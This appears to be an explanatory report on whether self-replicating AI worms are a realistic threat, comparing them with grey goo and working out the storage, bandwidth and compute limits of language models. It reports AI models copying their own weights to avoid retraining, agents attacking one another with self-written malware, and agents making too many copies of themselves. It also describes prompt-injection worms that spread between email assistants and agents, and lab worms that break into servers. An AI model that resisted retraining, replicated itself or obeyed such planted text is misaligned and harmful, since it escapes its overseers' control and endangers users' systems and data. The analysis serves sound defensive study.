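# Self-replicating AI malware: whether it is a realistic threat, and how the size of language models limits it

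## What is self-replicating AI malware, and why is it compared to grey goo?

Self-replicating AI malware is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to the next and uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decide what to do on each of them. Researchers built working examples under controlled conditions in 2026. The comparison with grey goo, the runaway nanomachines of 1980s speculation, dates from a few months earlier. It was made with some doubt, because language models are huge files that need powerful chips, while malware has usually been small and needed little computing power. Much of the argument about the danger is about this mismatch.

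A worm is malware that copies itself between computers without a person's help. It has to find a host (a computer or device it can infect), get in, perhaps through a software flaw or with a stolen password, and start a copy of itself there. The copy then does the same. Infections after the first cost the attacker almost nothing, so a worm can do damage far out of proportion to the effort behind it. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Later that year, NotPetya cost its victims more than $10 billion.

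Both were fixed worms. Their creators chose the ways in beforehand, and where none of those worked, the worm could not spread. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this "encoded logic" and contrast it with "generated logic", in which a language model examines each host, tries an approach and uses the result to decide what to try next. The difference matters most to defenders, because patching the flaws a fixed worm relies on stops it, while a worm that improvises can look for other routes. A patch for the flaw behind WannaCry and NotPetya had existed for months, but too few organisations had installed it. An improvising worm still needs a weakness to exploit and a model good enough to find it. Guan and colleagues also see a change in the economics. Skilled human teams can tailor an attack to one target but are slow and expensive, and fixed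 worms are cheap but indiscriminate, whereas an AI worm might be both cheap and tailored.

Describing what such a worm would have to bring with it requires a few terms. A trained language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Their count is the usual measure of a model's size and often appears in its name. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, which was used in several experiments in 2026, has about 27 billion. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are about three quarters of an English word on average, and it writes them one at a time, with a new round of calculation for each. Large models usually run on GPUs, chips first used for computer graphics that can do a great many multiplications at once. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run. A closed model's weights stay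 on the company's servers, and the company can monitor or refuse requests.

A model by itself only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, turns that text into action by giving the model a task, running the commands it writes and feeding the results back to it for the next step. An AI worm therefore needs both a harness, which can be small, and access to a set of weights, which is large.

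### Clark's comparison

The grey goo comparison comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, in *Import AI 432*, the 20 October 2025 issue of his newsletter on AI research. Clark was writing about a prototype from the security firm Dreadnode that used a language model already present on a Windows PC to gain higher privileges there. He recalled that people in nanotechnology had once imagined tiny machines that would eat through their environment to make endless copies of themselves, but said that nothing like this had happened. He wrote that the advance of AI and the spread of AI software "might eventually make it possible" for intelligent malware to do something similar. But he added that, given the "size and computational footprints" of language models, such a goo would have to live as a parasite on the machines it ran on.

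"Parasitic" here means that the malware depends on the computing power, memory and network of the machines it infects. Grey goo is similar in that it would build copies of itself from whatever was around it. But unlike grey goo, which would consume its surroundings, this kind of worm needs its host to keep working. If it crashes the host, it loses the processor that runs its model.

Clark's prediction was more cautious than the grey goo image suggests. He wrote in the item's heading that "we're very close", but he was referring to malware that runs a model locally, as Dreadnode's prototype did. That prototype attacked only the machine it was on. Clark gave no date or odds for self-replicating malware, and he did not predict that it would overrun the internet or that a model would begin copying itself without being told to. He pointed out that most computers come with neither a language model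 nor a chip powerful enough to run one, and he hoped that prototypes like Dreadnode's would push people to isolate the models on their devices before anyone hijacked them.

By August 2026 Clark no longer wrote "eventually". In *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) described the worm that Guan and colleagues had built under the heading "Self-sustaining and self-replicating AI viruses are here". (Strictly, a virus attaches itself to another program or file, so this was a worm.) The worm had spread only through an isolated network in which the researchers had planted the weaknesses themselves, so "here" meant in the laboratory. Clark had also changed his image of the threat. He now described the future internet as an ecology of attacking and defending agents, some of which might find niches where they live off infrastructure beyond human control, and he suggested that people may need to release agents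 of their own to act as white blood cells. A niche seems a better comparison than goo that covers everything, because a worm that needs large chips can survive only where it finds them.

### Three different things called AI worms

Part of the confusion about the danger arises because people use "AI worm" for programs that have little in common technically. The size of language models is a serious obstacle to only one of them.

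Clark had in mind a worm in which a model chooses the actions while the worm spreads. Such a worm can carry its model to each machine it infects, or use a model already installed on that machine or another one. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents break into test servers and copy a complete model onto them, which for the largest model meant transferring about 119 gigabytes of weights each time. The worm that Guan and colleagues built installs its model only on infected machines with a suitable GPU, and its copies on weaker devices send their queries to those machines. Dreadnode's prototype, which did not spread, used a model belonging to the PC's owner. The term "AI worm" fits this group best because the AI is used during the infection itself.

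A conventional worm that people write with AI's help is different from self-replicating AI malware. In September 2026 the security company Calif demonstrated one that spreads through calls on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) explains that a call from someone on the victim's friend list can take over the victim's account, even while the phone is still ringing, and that account can then call the victim's own friends. According to Calif, AI can already do most of the work on such a project. The team found the bug and wrote a first exploit in about two days, then built the worm in one more week, though Calif's timeline shows nineteen days between the engineers' learning of the bug and a polished demonstration on Android and iPhone, including some lost because WeChat had banned their accounts. Calif says a worm on this scale used to take a larger team months.

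In that case, however, only a fixed exploit of the old kind spreads from phone to phone. The developers used the model beforehand, on their own side, so its size doesn't limit the worm. The old remedy of blocking the exploit also worked. Tencent, which owns WeChat, had done this for all users by 28 August, and TNW's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm* found no reports of anyone using the exploit in a real attack.

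The last of the three, the prompt worm, is a piece of text that induces one AI assistant to pass the same text to the next. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built one for AI email assistants and called it Morris II, after the Morris worm of 1988. These assistants search stored mail for relevant passages and give them to a language model, which drafts a reply. Models do not reliably distinguish text to read from instructions to follow, so a hostile email can lead the model to include private data and a copy of the hostile text in its reply. The copy is then stored in the recipient's mail, where another assistant may retrieve it. The same researchers built a filter that caught every instance in their tests, with a false alarm rate of 1.5%. They worked in a controlled environment and, as Elgan notes in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative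 AI systems*, did not try the worm on a publicly available assistant. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, likewise treats it as a demonstration that such a worm is possible, which is different from an uncontrolled outbreak in public email. Later work studied networks of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools and exchange messages. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) mentions the "prompt infection" of Lee and Tiwari, in which hostile instructions pass between cooperating agents. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ClawWorm*, used a private test network to attack OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active installations. Their attack succeeded in 64.5% of 1,800 trials and spread up to five steps from agent to agent. The spread faded mainly because the models garbled the text as they passed it on.

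A prompt worm needs no weights of its own, since every victim already runs a model or rents access to one, so the size limit hardly affects it. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* extends the idea to whole agents. It describes how an OpenClaw agent, which is defined by about 50 kilobytes of text files, could copy those files to another computer and start the copy there. That is less than a two-millionth of the 119 gigabytes that Air and colleagues' agents had to move. But the copy still needs access to someone's model, and if a commercial provider runs that model, the provider can notice the copy and cut it off. Guan and colleagues emphasize that no provider can do this to their worm, which runs an open-weight model on stolen hardware. It is therefore hard for an attacker to make a worm that is both very small and very independent.

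### Who sets it going

In nearly every case above, a person built the malware and told it to spread. A separate worry is that a model might copy itself on its own initiative. Air and colleagues distinguish capability (whether a system can replicate if it tries) from propensity (whether it tries). They measured only capability, since their prompt told the agent to break in and copy the model. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* made the same point. One of them, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, called the result "more a worm with a planner attached", and another, Jeff Watkins, thought criminals with AI agents were a more realistic near-term concern than a frontier model roaming the internet. Between these two cases is a worm that gets out by accident. Calif warns that a laboratory accident or the theft of an unfinished version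 would be enough.

The evidence on whether models tend to replicate without being told to is thinner, and it depends heavily on what counts as replication. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models without telling them to replicate. In one task, the agent had to keep an online service fast as demand rose, and it could do so by starting more copies of itself on a cluster of machines it controlled. Some copying was appropriate, so the researchers measured whether the agent made more copies than it needed. Over ten trials, Claude Sonnet 4 started 20 copies and never exceeded the need, while Qwen-2.5-72B started 66 and exceeded it every time. More than half of the models showed a marked tendency to make too many copies. This shows poor restraint, but it is hard to call it a step towards a worm, because the agents had permission to use the cluster, made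 their copies with a standard administrative command and did not break into anyone's computer.

A test in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) is more disquieting because the models wrote self-replicating malware without being asked to. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. The agents soon took one another for saboteurs and attacked, using the malware among other methods. The malware consisted of ordinary scripts that did not contain the models themselves, so it resembles WeWorm more than Clark's goo.

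Models have also tried to copy their own weights, mostly in situations that researchers had arranged to provoke it. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus did so in 35 to 80% of trials, after training on documents indicating that its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The control rate was 0.5%. But they also cite a December 2025 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute said it had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as models' measured ability at replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% in two years. Air and colleagues expect, perhaps rightly, that training models to work for longer and more independently will strengthen the tendency.

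For now, model size limits a runaway AI more than it limits a criminal. Someone releasing an AI worm can choose an open-weight model that suits the target machines. A frontier model acting on its own would first have to copy its weights off its developer's servers, or recreate them, and then find hardware large enough to run them. Air and colleagues acknowledge both barriers but add that a capable system might use a smaller model instead.

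## Why did grey goo not happen, and does the reasoning carry over to software?

Grey goo never happened because nobody built the machine it required. Scientists disagreed about whether anyone could, and by 2004 Eric Drexler, the engineer who had raised the alarm, thought nobody would have a reason to. Even if someone had built it, physical limits would have slowed the goo down and made it easy to notice. The argument about physical limits is the only one that carries over to software, and it does so only partly.

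### From self-reproducing automata to grey goo

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Living things reproduce without getting simpler, but machines seemed unable to, because a machine tool needs a full description of the product as well as the means to build it, and so is more complicated than what it makes. Von Neumann presented a solution in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, and in 1949 lectures published as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). It combines three machines with a written description. The constructor builds whatever the description specifies. The copier duplicates the description without acting on it. The controller runs both, attaches the new copy to the newly built machine and releases it. If the description is of these three machines, the result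 is a complete duplicate that can do the same again. The description does not have to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress, because the copier duplicates it separately.

To simplify the problem, von Neumann assumed that his machine floated among an unlimited supply of ready-made parts, such as girders, switches and simple muscles, and he left fuel and energy for later. He admitted in the 1949 lectures that taking the parts for granted threw out half of the problem, possibly "the more important half". He also warned against choosing parts that are too large and capable, because starting with parts as complex as whole organisms assumes what the theory is supposed to explain.

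Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) applied the idea to machines the size of molecules. His "assemblers" would build things by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision, and some could build more assemblers. In a passage reprinted in Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), he sketched a replicator much like von Neumann's, with an instruction tape, a tape reader, several arms and a simple computer. He estimated that it would need under 150 million atoms, about 100 million of them for the computer, and allowed a billion in total to be safe. The computer was therefore the largest part of the replicator, as the model is in an AI worm that carries its own.

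Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The name "grey goo" referred to the idea that a replicator could wipe out life and still be less interesting than a single species of weed, and had little to do with colour or texture.

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in *Wired* magazine, brought the warning to a much wider public. Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". He feared robots and engineered organisms as well as nanomachines, because all of them might copy themselves and building them would take only knowledge, without large facilities or rare materials. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years, but replication there worried him less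 because, he wrote, at worst it disabled a machine or took down a network. That looks too relaxed after NotPetya, though he was right that a program spreading through a network does not consume physical matter.

### Freitas's limits

The same year, Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, published the first detailed calculation of what grey goo could do, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). "Ecophagy" means the eating of an ecosystem. Freitas assumed that someone had built the replicators and asked how fast they could consume the living world.

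One estimate was that self-replicating nanomachines could consume the biosphere in about two hours if nothing held them back. The smallest plausible replicator would have some 70 million atoms and could copy itself in perhaps 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes, and each kind can digest only certain things. Replicators carried by the wind from a single place would take about a month to cover the Earth, but an attacker could cut this to 40 minutes by releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites.

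Raw material was a more serious limit. The designs of the time were up to 8% sulphur by weight, while living matter contains about 0.2%, so Freitas estimated that waiting for sulphur could make copying as much as 41 times slower. He thought careful design could avoid most other shortages. The goo would consume plants rather than the ground because living matter provides both carbon and fuel, while the natural radioactivity of rock supplies at most a few trillionths of the power the machines would need. Even so, building a kilogram of replicators would take about 100 megajoules, roughly five times the energy in a kilogram of wood.

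Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat, which Freitas considered the most restrictive limit. He calculated the shortest time in which the replicators could convert the last half of the biosphere without heating the Earth's surface beyond a given point. The figures below come from his simplified model, which leaves out the greenhouse effect.

| Warming of the Earth's surface | Shortest time for the last doubling |
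|---|---|
| 4°C | about 20 months |
| 19°C | about 4 months |
| 39°C | about 46 days |
| 92°C (water boils) | about 12 days |

If the replicators limited warming to 19°C, heat would begin to slow their growth when they made up only 0.001% of the mass of living things. From then on, each doubling would take about twice as long as the one before, and the remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months. Faster replicators would produce more heat and be detected sooner. Slower ones might escape thermal detection, but they would need many years, during which people could find them by sampling soil and water. The slower ones would also have to consume living matter faster than it regrew, a rate Freitas put at between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter per year.

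Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined left time for a defence if somebody was watching. In one scenario, airborne replicators living on sunlight and carbon dioxide could darken the whole sky in two days, ignoring the time they need to spread. Only three and a half hours would pass between a 1% dimming and complete darkness. He hoped that dust monitors would catch them much earlier, and he recommended constant infrared surveillance from satellites, research on defences and a moratorium on building artificial life in hardware. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list reply, objected that a real arms race would be more devious than his scenarios and would produce other nanotechnological weapons first. It added that his numbers, even if all correct, did not show that there was a safe path.

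### Impossible, or merely unnecessary?

The chemist Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on carbon molecules, wrote in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". He argued that a device that guided every atom in a reaction would need many tiny fingers, which would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms.

Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His answer opens the exchange of letters that Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. He said an assembler would hold whole molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours. Smalley replied that chemistry this precise requires something like an enzyme, that enzymes work in water, and that nothing working in water can build a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Drexler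 said his design had no enzymes and used conveyors and positioning devices, as a factory does. The exchange ended with Smalley saying he thought very few reactions could work reliably this way.

The New Atlantis judged at the time that no one had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's ideas, but no one had built an assembler either. *Why the future needs Bill Joy* notes that von Neumann's machine was also unbuilt half a century after he described it, and that grey goo had proved harder to design than people first thought. Freitas and Merkle observe that Smalley's objections concern building things by pushing molecules together and have little to do with self-replication as such. The objections therefore don't apply to software, because a worm runs on chips that have already been made and needs no new chemistry.

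Drexler had stopped relying on free-living replicators long before this exchange. As he told Smalley, the factories in his 1992 book *Nanosystems* contained no swarms of roaming nanobots. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that machines that do not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient. The press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), still granted that runaway replicators were possible under the laws of physics. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler called the scenario an "obsolete distraction" and wished he had sooner described the technology as a desktop factory, no more mobile than a printer. Such a factory could make the parts for another factory without anything roaming around and feeding on its surroundings, so nobody would have an incentive to do the difficult engineering that grey goo required.

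This is a good argument about manufacturers, who want products rather than a swarm, but it does not apply to people who write worms, who want the copies to spread. Drexler also thought deliberate misuse was a much greater danger than accidents. He regretted the catchy name and wrote that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. That phrase describes an AI worm better than "grey goo" does.

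### What a replicator needs, and where a worm gets it

The blueprint of an AI worm is its harness and the model's weights, or only the harness if someone else runs the model. With the weights, it is huge by the standards of malware, but copying a file uses up almost nothing, whereas a nanomachine would have to assemble each copy of its instructions from atoms. The worm's blueprint is also easier to obtain. Joy's fear that knowledge alone would be enough was premature for nanotechnology, because even a perfect design for an assembler is useless without some way to build the first one. But anyone who has the file for an open-weight model and a suitable computer can run the model.

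**Material.** The software equivalent of goo's carbon is the host computer, with its storage, memory and chips. The comparison with grey goo is weakest here, because goo would turn other matter into more goo, but software cannot make chips. A worm that infects a million computers does not add to the number of computers in the world. It can spread only to machines that people have built, connected to a network and left running. In this respect it is closer to a disease than to goo, because it depends on hosts that it did not produce.

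Suitable chips limit an AI worm much as scarce sulphur limits the nanomachines in Freitas's calculation. A nanomachine short of sulphur could wait for more atoms to drift past, but waiting does not help a worm on a computer without a powerful enough chip. It has to use a smaller model or send its questions to another machine, as the copies on weak devices did in the experiment of Guan and colleagues. Freitas and Merkle describe a "vitamin architecture", in which designers deliberately make a replicator rely on a component it cannot produce, and a "broadcast architecture", in which the replicator's instructions come from outside and someone can stop sending them. An AI worm that rents a commercial model resembles the second. One that carries open weights does not, but it still depends on a GPU it cannot make, as in the vitamin architecture. This is a much weaker safeguard than Freitas and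 Merkle had in mind, because nobody keeps GPUs locked up, and they are already in homes, offices and data centres around the world.

Grey goo would have to find its own energy, while a worm runs on electricity that the host's owner pays for. A nanomachine would use most of its energy building copies of itself. An AI worm needs little energy to copy itself, but a great deal of computing each time it runs its model to select an action.

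A worm's computing produces heat, slows the machine down and adds to the electricity bill, so Freitas's trade-off between speed and being noticed has a counterpart here, though a much less strict one. The warming in his table follows from the laws of physics, and no replicator could hide it from a thermometer. A busy GPU reveals a worm only if somebody checks, and it is poor evidence on a machine whose owner runs AI software anyway. However, an owner can switch a computer off, which stops the copy on it for at least as long as the machine stays off, whereas goo that fed on plants and sunlight would have no switch.

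A replicator needs **machinery to build copies** of itself, which is the half of the problem that von Neumann set aside and that Drexler and Smalley argued over. A worm finds this machinery already in place. The network and the file system do the work of von Neumann's copier, and the host's operating system acts as the constructor when it turns a stored file into a running program. The worm's "parts" are complete, working computers. Von Neumann warned theorists that assuming parts this large would define the problem away, but the size of the parts also explains why computer worms have existed since the 1980s and nanomachine replicators do not exist.

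Unlike von Neumann's machine, which could freely take the girders floating around it, a worm has to break in before it can use any of this machinery, because computers have owners who try to keep strangers out. Fixed worms spread widely when very many machines shared the same flaw, and Freitas expected something similar of nanomachines. A replicator that could digest all of nature would be very hard to design, so he saw the greatest near-term risk in simple ones that fed on a single uniform, energy-rich material, such as the rubber in tyres or the tar in asphalt. A language model lets a worm exploit a wider range of flaws, but it also limits which machines the worm can use, because the model has to run somewhere.

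**A way to handle errors.** In von Neumann's scheme, a random change in the constructor, copier or controller would usually prevent complete reproduction. Changes in the description would be passed on, and most would probably be lethal, but a few would survive as inherited mutations. Computers copy files exactly and can check the result, so an AI worm's weights should arrive unchanged, and the worm is unlikely to evolve by random mutation as bacteria do.

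The model can still make mistakes, but an AI worm can try something else after a failure. Von Neumann observed that living things carry on and work around damage, whereas the computers of his day stopped at the first fault so that an engineer could find it. A fixed worm resembles those computers. An AI worm's tolerance of failure is probably its most lifelike trait, and is unrelated to its ability to copy itself.

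### Whether the defenders' advantages carry over

Freitas thought defenders with equally good technology would have three advantages while the replicators were still multiplying. They could prepare in advance, they could concentrate on attacking while the replicators had to both grow and hide, and they would only have to disable complex machines, which would be easier than building them.

Preparation carries over best. Software companies can send a patch to millions of machines from one place, and organisations can keep backups, without releasing anything that replicates. But these measures protect only those who use them, and WannaCry infected machines that had not installed the available patch. The advantage of concentrating on the attack is smaller on a computer network than in Freitas's scenario, where a nanomachine hunter could destroy every replicator it met. A hospital's security staff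 have to remove a worm from machines that doctors are using. Disabling things is easy for both sides. Defenders can wipe an infected computer, but a worm can just as easily encrypt the owner's files, which are much harder to recover.

Freitas admitted that once replicators stopped growing and began destroying, only advance preparation would remain fully effective. A worm doesn't need a separate destructive stage, because each copy can do damage as soon as it arrives. Defenders fix the vulnerabilities a worm has used, while attackers can release a new version or, with an AI worm, leave some of the adapting to the model. Freitas's calculations can't be used to predict who would win, because they depend on heat and chemistry, which stay the same however either side adapts.

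The failure of grey goo is therefore weak evidence that AI worms will fail. Nobody built the assembler that grey goo required, and manufacturers had no motive to make goo. Billions of working computers already exist, researchers have built an AI worm in a laboratory, and criminals and states have had motives to make worms for decades. Grey goo's history also doesn't support the idea that a worm could consume everything in its path, because a worm cannot make more computers to run on. Von Neumann held that calling an automaton good or bad is meaningless without specifying the surroundings in which it has to operate. For an AI worm that carries its own model, those surroundings are the computers with enough memory and processing power to run the model.

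## How much memory, bandwidth and computing does a language model need?

A worm that carries its own language model needs enough memory to hold the weights, enough bandwidth to copy them over a network and enough computing power to run them at a useful speed. Simple arithmetic gives a fair estimate of each requirement, and the amounts vary widely between models. A well-equipped home computer can hold an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, and an ordinary broadband connection can deliver it in under twenty minutes. The largest models would take days to copy over the same connection and need dozens of data-centre GPUs.

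### Storage and copying

A model's size follows from its number of parameters and the number of bits that each weight takes up:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers usually publish each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes up two bytes. At that precision Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google, takes up about 52 GB. Quantisation rounds each weight to fit into fewer bits. At 4 bits the same model takes up 13 GB.

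Real files are slightly larger than the formula gives. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so the file must also store a scale for interpreting those values for each small group of weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, assumes 0.54 bytes per parameter for a 4-bit model, which would make this model 14 GB. Google's memory figures, which allow for some overhead, are 57.7 GB at 16 bits, 28.8 GB at 8 bits and 14.4 GB at 4 bits. The computer also needs memory for its operating system and everything else it runs, so LM Studio, a program for running models at home, lists 17 GB as the minimum system memory on the model's download page, *gemma-4-26b-a4b*.

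Network speeds are in bits per second, so the copying time is:

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ connection speed

At 100 megabits per second, the 13 GB of the 4-bit Gemma model takes about 17 minutes to transfer. Older worms were much smaller. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) calls Slammer the fastest computer worm in history. It fitted into a single network packet, with a total length of 404 bytes according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (Weaver, Staniford and colleagues). The Gemma model is some 32 million times as large.

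The seventeen-minute estimate also assumes that the sender can upload at 100 megabits per second, but many home connections upload much more slowly than they download. At 20 megabits per second, the copy would take almost an hour and a half. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) points out that a worm could avoid the slow upload by having each new host download the weights from a public website. The worm would then depend on a website whose owner could remove the file, although popular open-weight models are available in many places.

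### Speed, and why some large models run on weak machines

For each token that a model writes, the processor has to fetch weights from memory and do calculations with them. When a model is handling a single conversation, the fetching usually takes longer than the calculating, and this sets an upper limit on its speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a processor can read from its memory. It is around 50 GB per second on an ordinary desktop computer and around 1,000 GB per second on a high-end gaming GPU. Gemma 4 31B, the largest in its family, is a "dense" model, which means it uses all of its weights for every token. At 4 bits per weight, the processor has to read 15.5 GB for each token, so the desktop could generate at most about three tokens per second and the GPU about 65.

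The 26-billion-parameter version is slightly smaller but much faster, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain 128 small networks called experts, and for each token the model selects eight of them and also uses one that is always active. According to LM Studio, which reproduces Google's description, the model uses only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token and runs almost as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model. At 4 bits it reads about 1.9 GB per token, which raises the desktop's limit from three tokens per second to about 26.

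This design reduces how much data is read from memory for each token, but not how much memory the model needs. The next token may need different experts, so Google advises loading all 26 billion parameters into memory. Mixture-of-experts models therefore suit machines with plenty of slow memory, such as many old servers and some home computers. They don't help on devices with very little memory, and they take as long to copy as a dense model of the same total size.

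Real machines can fall well short of this limit. Findley (2026), in *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon*, ran the model on a 2013 server that has no GPU and cost less than $300. The model generated about 5.2 tokens per second and read its input at about 16. Its weights were stored at 8 bits, so generating each token required reading about 3.8 GB from memory. Each of the server's two processors can read up to about 60 GB per second, so one alone could in theory generate nearly 16 tokens per second, about three times the measured speed.

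The likely reason is that the processors were too slow at arithmetic. A model does about two arithmetic operations per active weight for each token, or 7.6 billion here, and Findley's processors predate the instructions that the fastest software relies on. Reading was only three times as fast as writing, which also suggests that arithmetic was the limit. Reading is normally much faster because a model can process many input tokens together and fetch each weight once for the whole batch, but that advantage shrinks if the processor can't keep up with the arithmetic.

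For an agent, slow reading is as much of a problem as slow writing. If each step meant reading 8,000 tokens of command output and writing 500 tokens in response, Findley's server would take about ten minutes per step, more than eight of them for reading. That delay would frustrate a person waiting for an answer, but a worm could still operate at that speed, provided that nobody noticed the server running at full load.

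The formulas also leave out the work of getting the software to run correctly, as Findley's experience shows. At first it would not run on his processors. Then it produced fluent nonsense in several languages, because a missing routine left some 240 intermediate results uncalculated for every token. He had tried to solve the problem with a free model, which came close but failed. Claude then found the fault and wrote the repair, while Findley ran the tests and judged the output. A worm on an unfamiliar machine might have to solve the same sort of problem without a person's help before its own model could run there.

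### Working memory

Besides the weights, memory must hold the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so that the model does not have to recompute them each time it generates a new token. The cache grows with the length of the text.

Epoch AI used a simple sum to work out the largest model that fits on a single gaming GPU:

memory needed = weights + KV cache + overhead

An RTX 4090, a card with 24 GB of memory, can hold a model of up to about 27 billion parameters quantized to 4 bits. The weights take 14.6 GB, the cache for 8,000 tokens takes 7.1 GB and the supporting software takes about 2.1 GB, which fills the card. The newer RTX 5090, with 32 GB, can hold about 40 billion parameters.

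Eight thousand tokens is only about 6,000 words. Reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, can average 20,000 tokens per answer, and Epoch AI estimates that the cache would then need about 16 GB, more than the weights. Newer designs shrink the cache. Some layers of Gemma 4 26B, for instance, use only the last 1,024 tokens. But an AI worm's context fills quickly with command results, error messages and notes on what it has tried. On a machine where the weights barely fit, the worm would have to keep discarding or summarising this material.

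### Why the largest models cannot spread this way now

Nolan (2026) reports an outside estimate that some frontier models have more than 5 trillion parameters (*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Fortune). A model with 5 trillion parameters would take up 5 terabytes at 8 bits per weight. The table compares it with smaller models, including the 119 GB one that Air and colleagues' agents copied between test servers. The GPU column counts only the memory for the weights.

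| What has to be copied | Size | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Time at 1 Gbit/s | 80 GB GPUs to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer's packet | 404 bytes | 0.03 milliseconds | 0.003 milliseconds | none |
| 26 billion parameters at 4 bits | 13 GB | 17 minutes | under 2 minutes | 1 |
| The model in Air and colleagues' test | 119 GB | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes | 2 |
| 1.6 trillion parameters at 4 bits | 800 GB | 18 hours | 1.8 hours | 10 |
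| 5 trillion parameters at 8 bits | 5 TB | 4.6 days | 11 hours | 63 |

The fourth row corresponds to DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the largest open-weight models, which few people have anywhere to run.

The 5 trillion figure is uncertain, because the developers of closed models rarely publish their sizes. One way to estimate a model's size is to test it on obscure facts, since a model with more weights can store more of them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) used this method to estimate 5.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.7 trillion for GPT-5.5. But Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and found that it had raised negative scores to zero, which favoured small models, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. After they corrected for both, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to around 1.5 trillion, and they put Claude Opus 4.7 at around 1.1 trillion.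 They don't trust the new numbers either, and they regard the size of the change as a sign that the method isn't reliable yet.

The disagreement does not matter much for a worm, because a frontier model would be too large to run on a home computer under either estimate. Even a model with 1.1 trillion parameters would take up 1.1 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter, fill 14 large GPUs and take a full day to copy at 100 megabits per second.

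A language model can be split across many small computers. Researchers at Anthropic split Gemma 4 26B across 15 Android TV boxes, though it ran slowly. A 5-terabyte model would need 313 PCs with 16 GB of memory each, even if it could use every byte. If each PC held one slice of the model, every token would have to pass through all of them in turn. With a delay of 20 milliseconds between one PC and the next, each token would take more than six seconds, and a 500-token instruction would take 52 minutes. The chain would stop whenever a PC went offline, unless a spare machine held the same slice.

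Jeff Watkins, an outside expert interviewed by Live Science, said it was "not currently feasible" for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself, because of the resources it needs. This seems right for homes and ordinary offices, but is less certain for data centres, which have suitable GPUs and much faster connections. At 10 gigabits per second, 5 terabytes takes only 67 minutes to copy. A frontier model could in principle move between such data centres, but they are few, expensive and busy, and their operators have a strong incentive to detect unauthorised use of 63 GPUs.

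### What a small model gives up

A worm's author can avoid these problems by using a small model, but it will be less capable. In August 2025, OpenAI released two models within days of each other: gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model that fits on a gaming GPU, and GPT-5, its best closed model at the time. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level science, the small model scored 62% and GPT-5 scored 85%, according to Epoch AI.

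A difference like that can matter more in a long task than in an exam. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it has an 82% chance of completing twenty steps without an error. At 95% per step, the chance is only 36%. The actual odds of success are better, because an agent can notice an error and try again, but a model that writes faulty code may also misread the error message. Zhou and Freeman found this pattern in their tests of replication, where models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. A good harness can make up for part of this weakness.

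Small models also store less knowledge. Some knowledge takes up little space because one rule covers many cases. For example, a model that has learned the grammar of a programming language can write programs it has never seen. But the year a particular college opened does not follow from anything else. Li calls such facts incompressible. Even if a model can narrow the date to the last 500 years, it still needs about nine bits to store the exact year, however it is trained.

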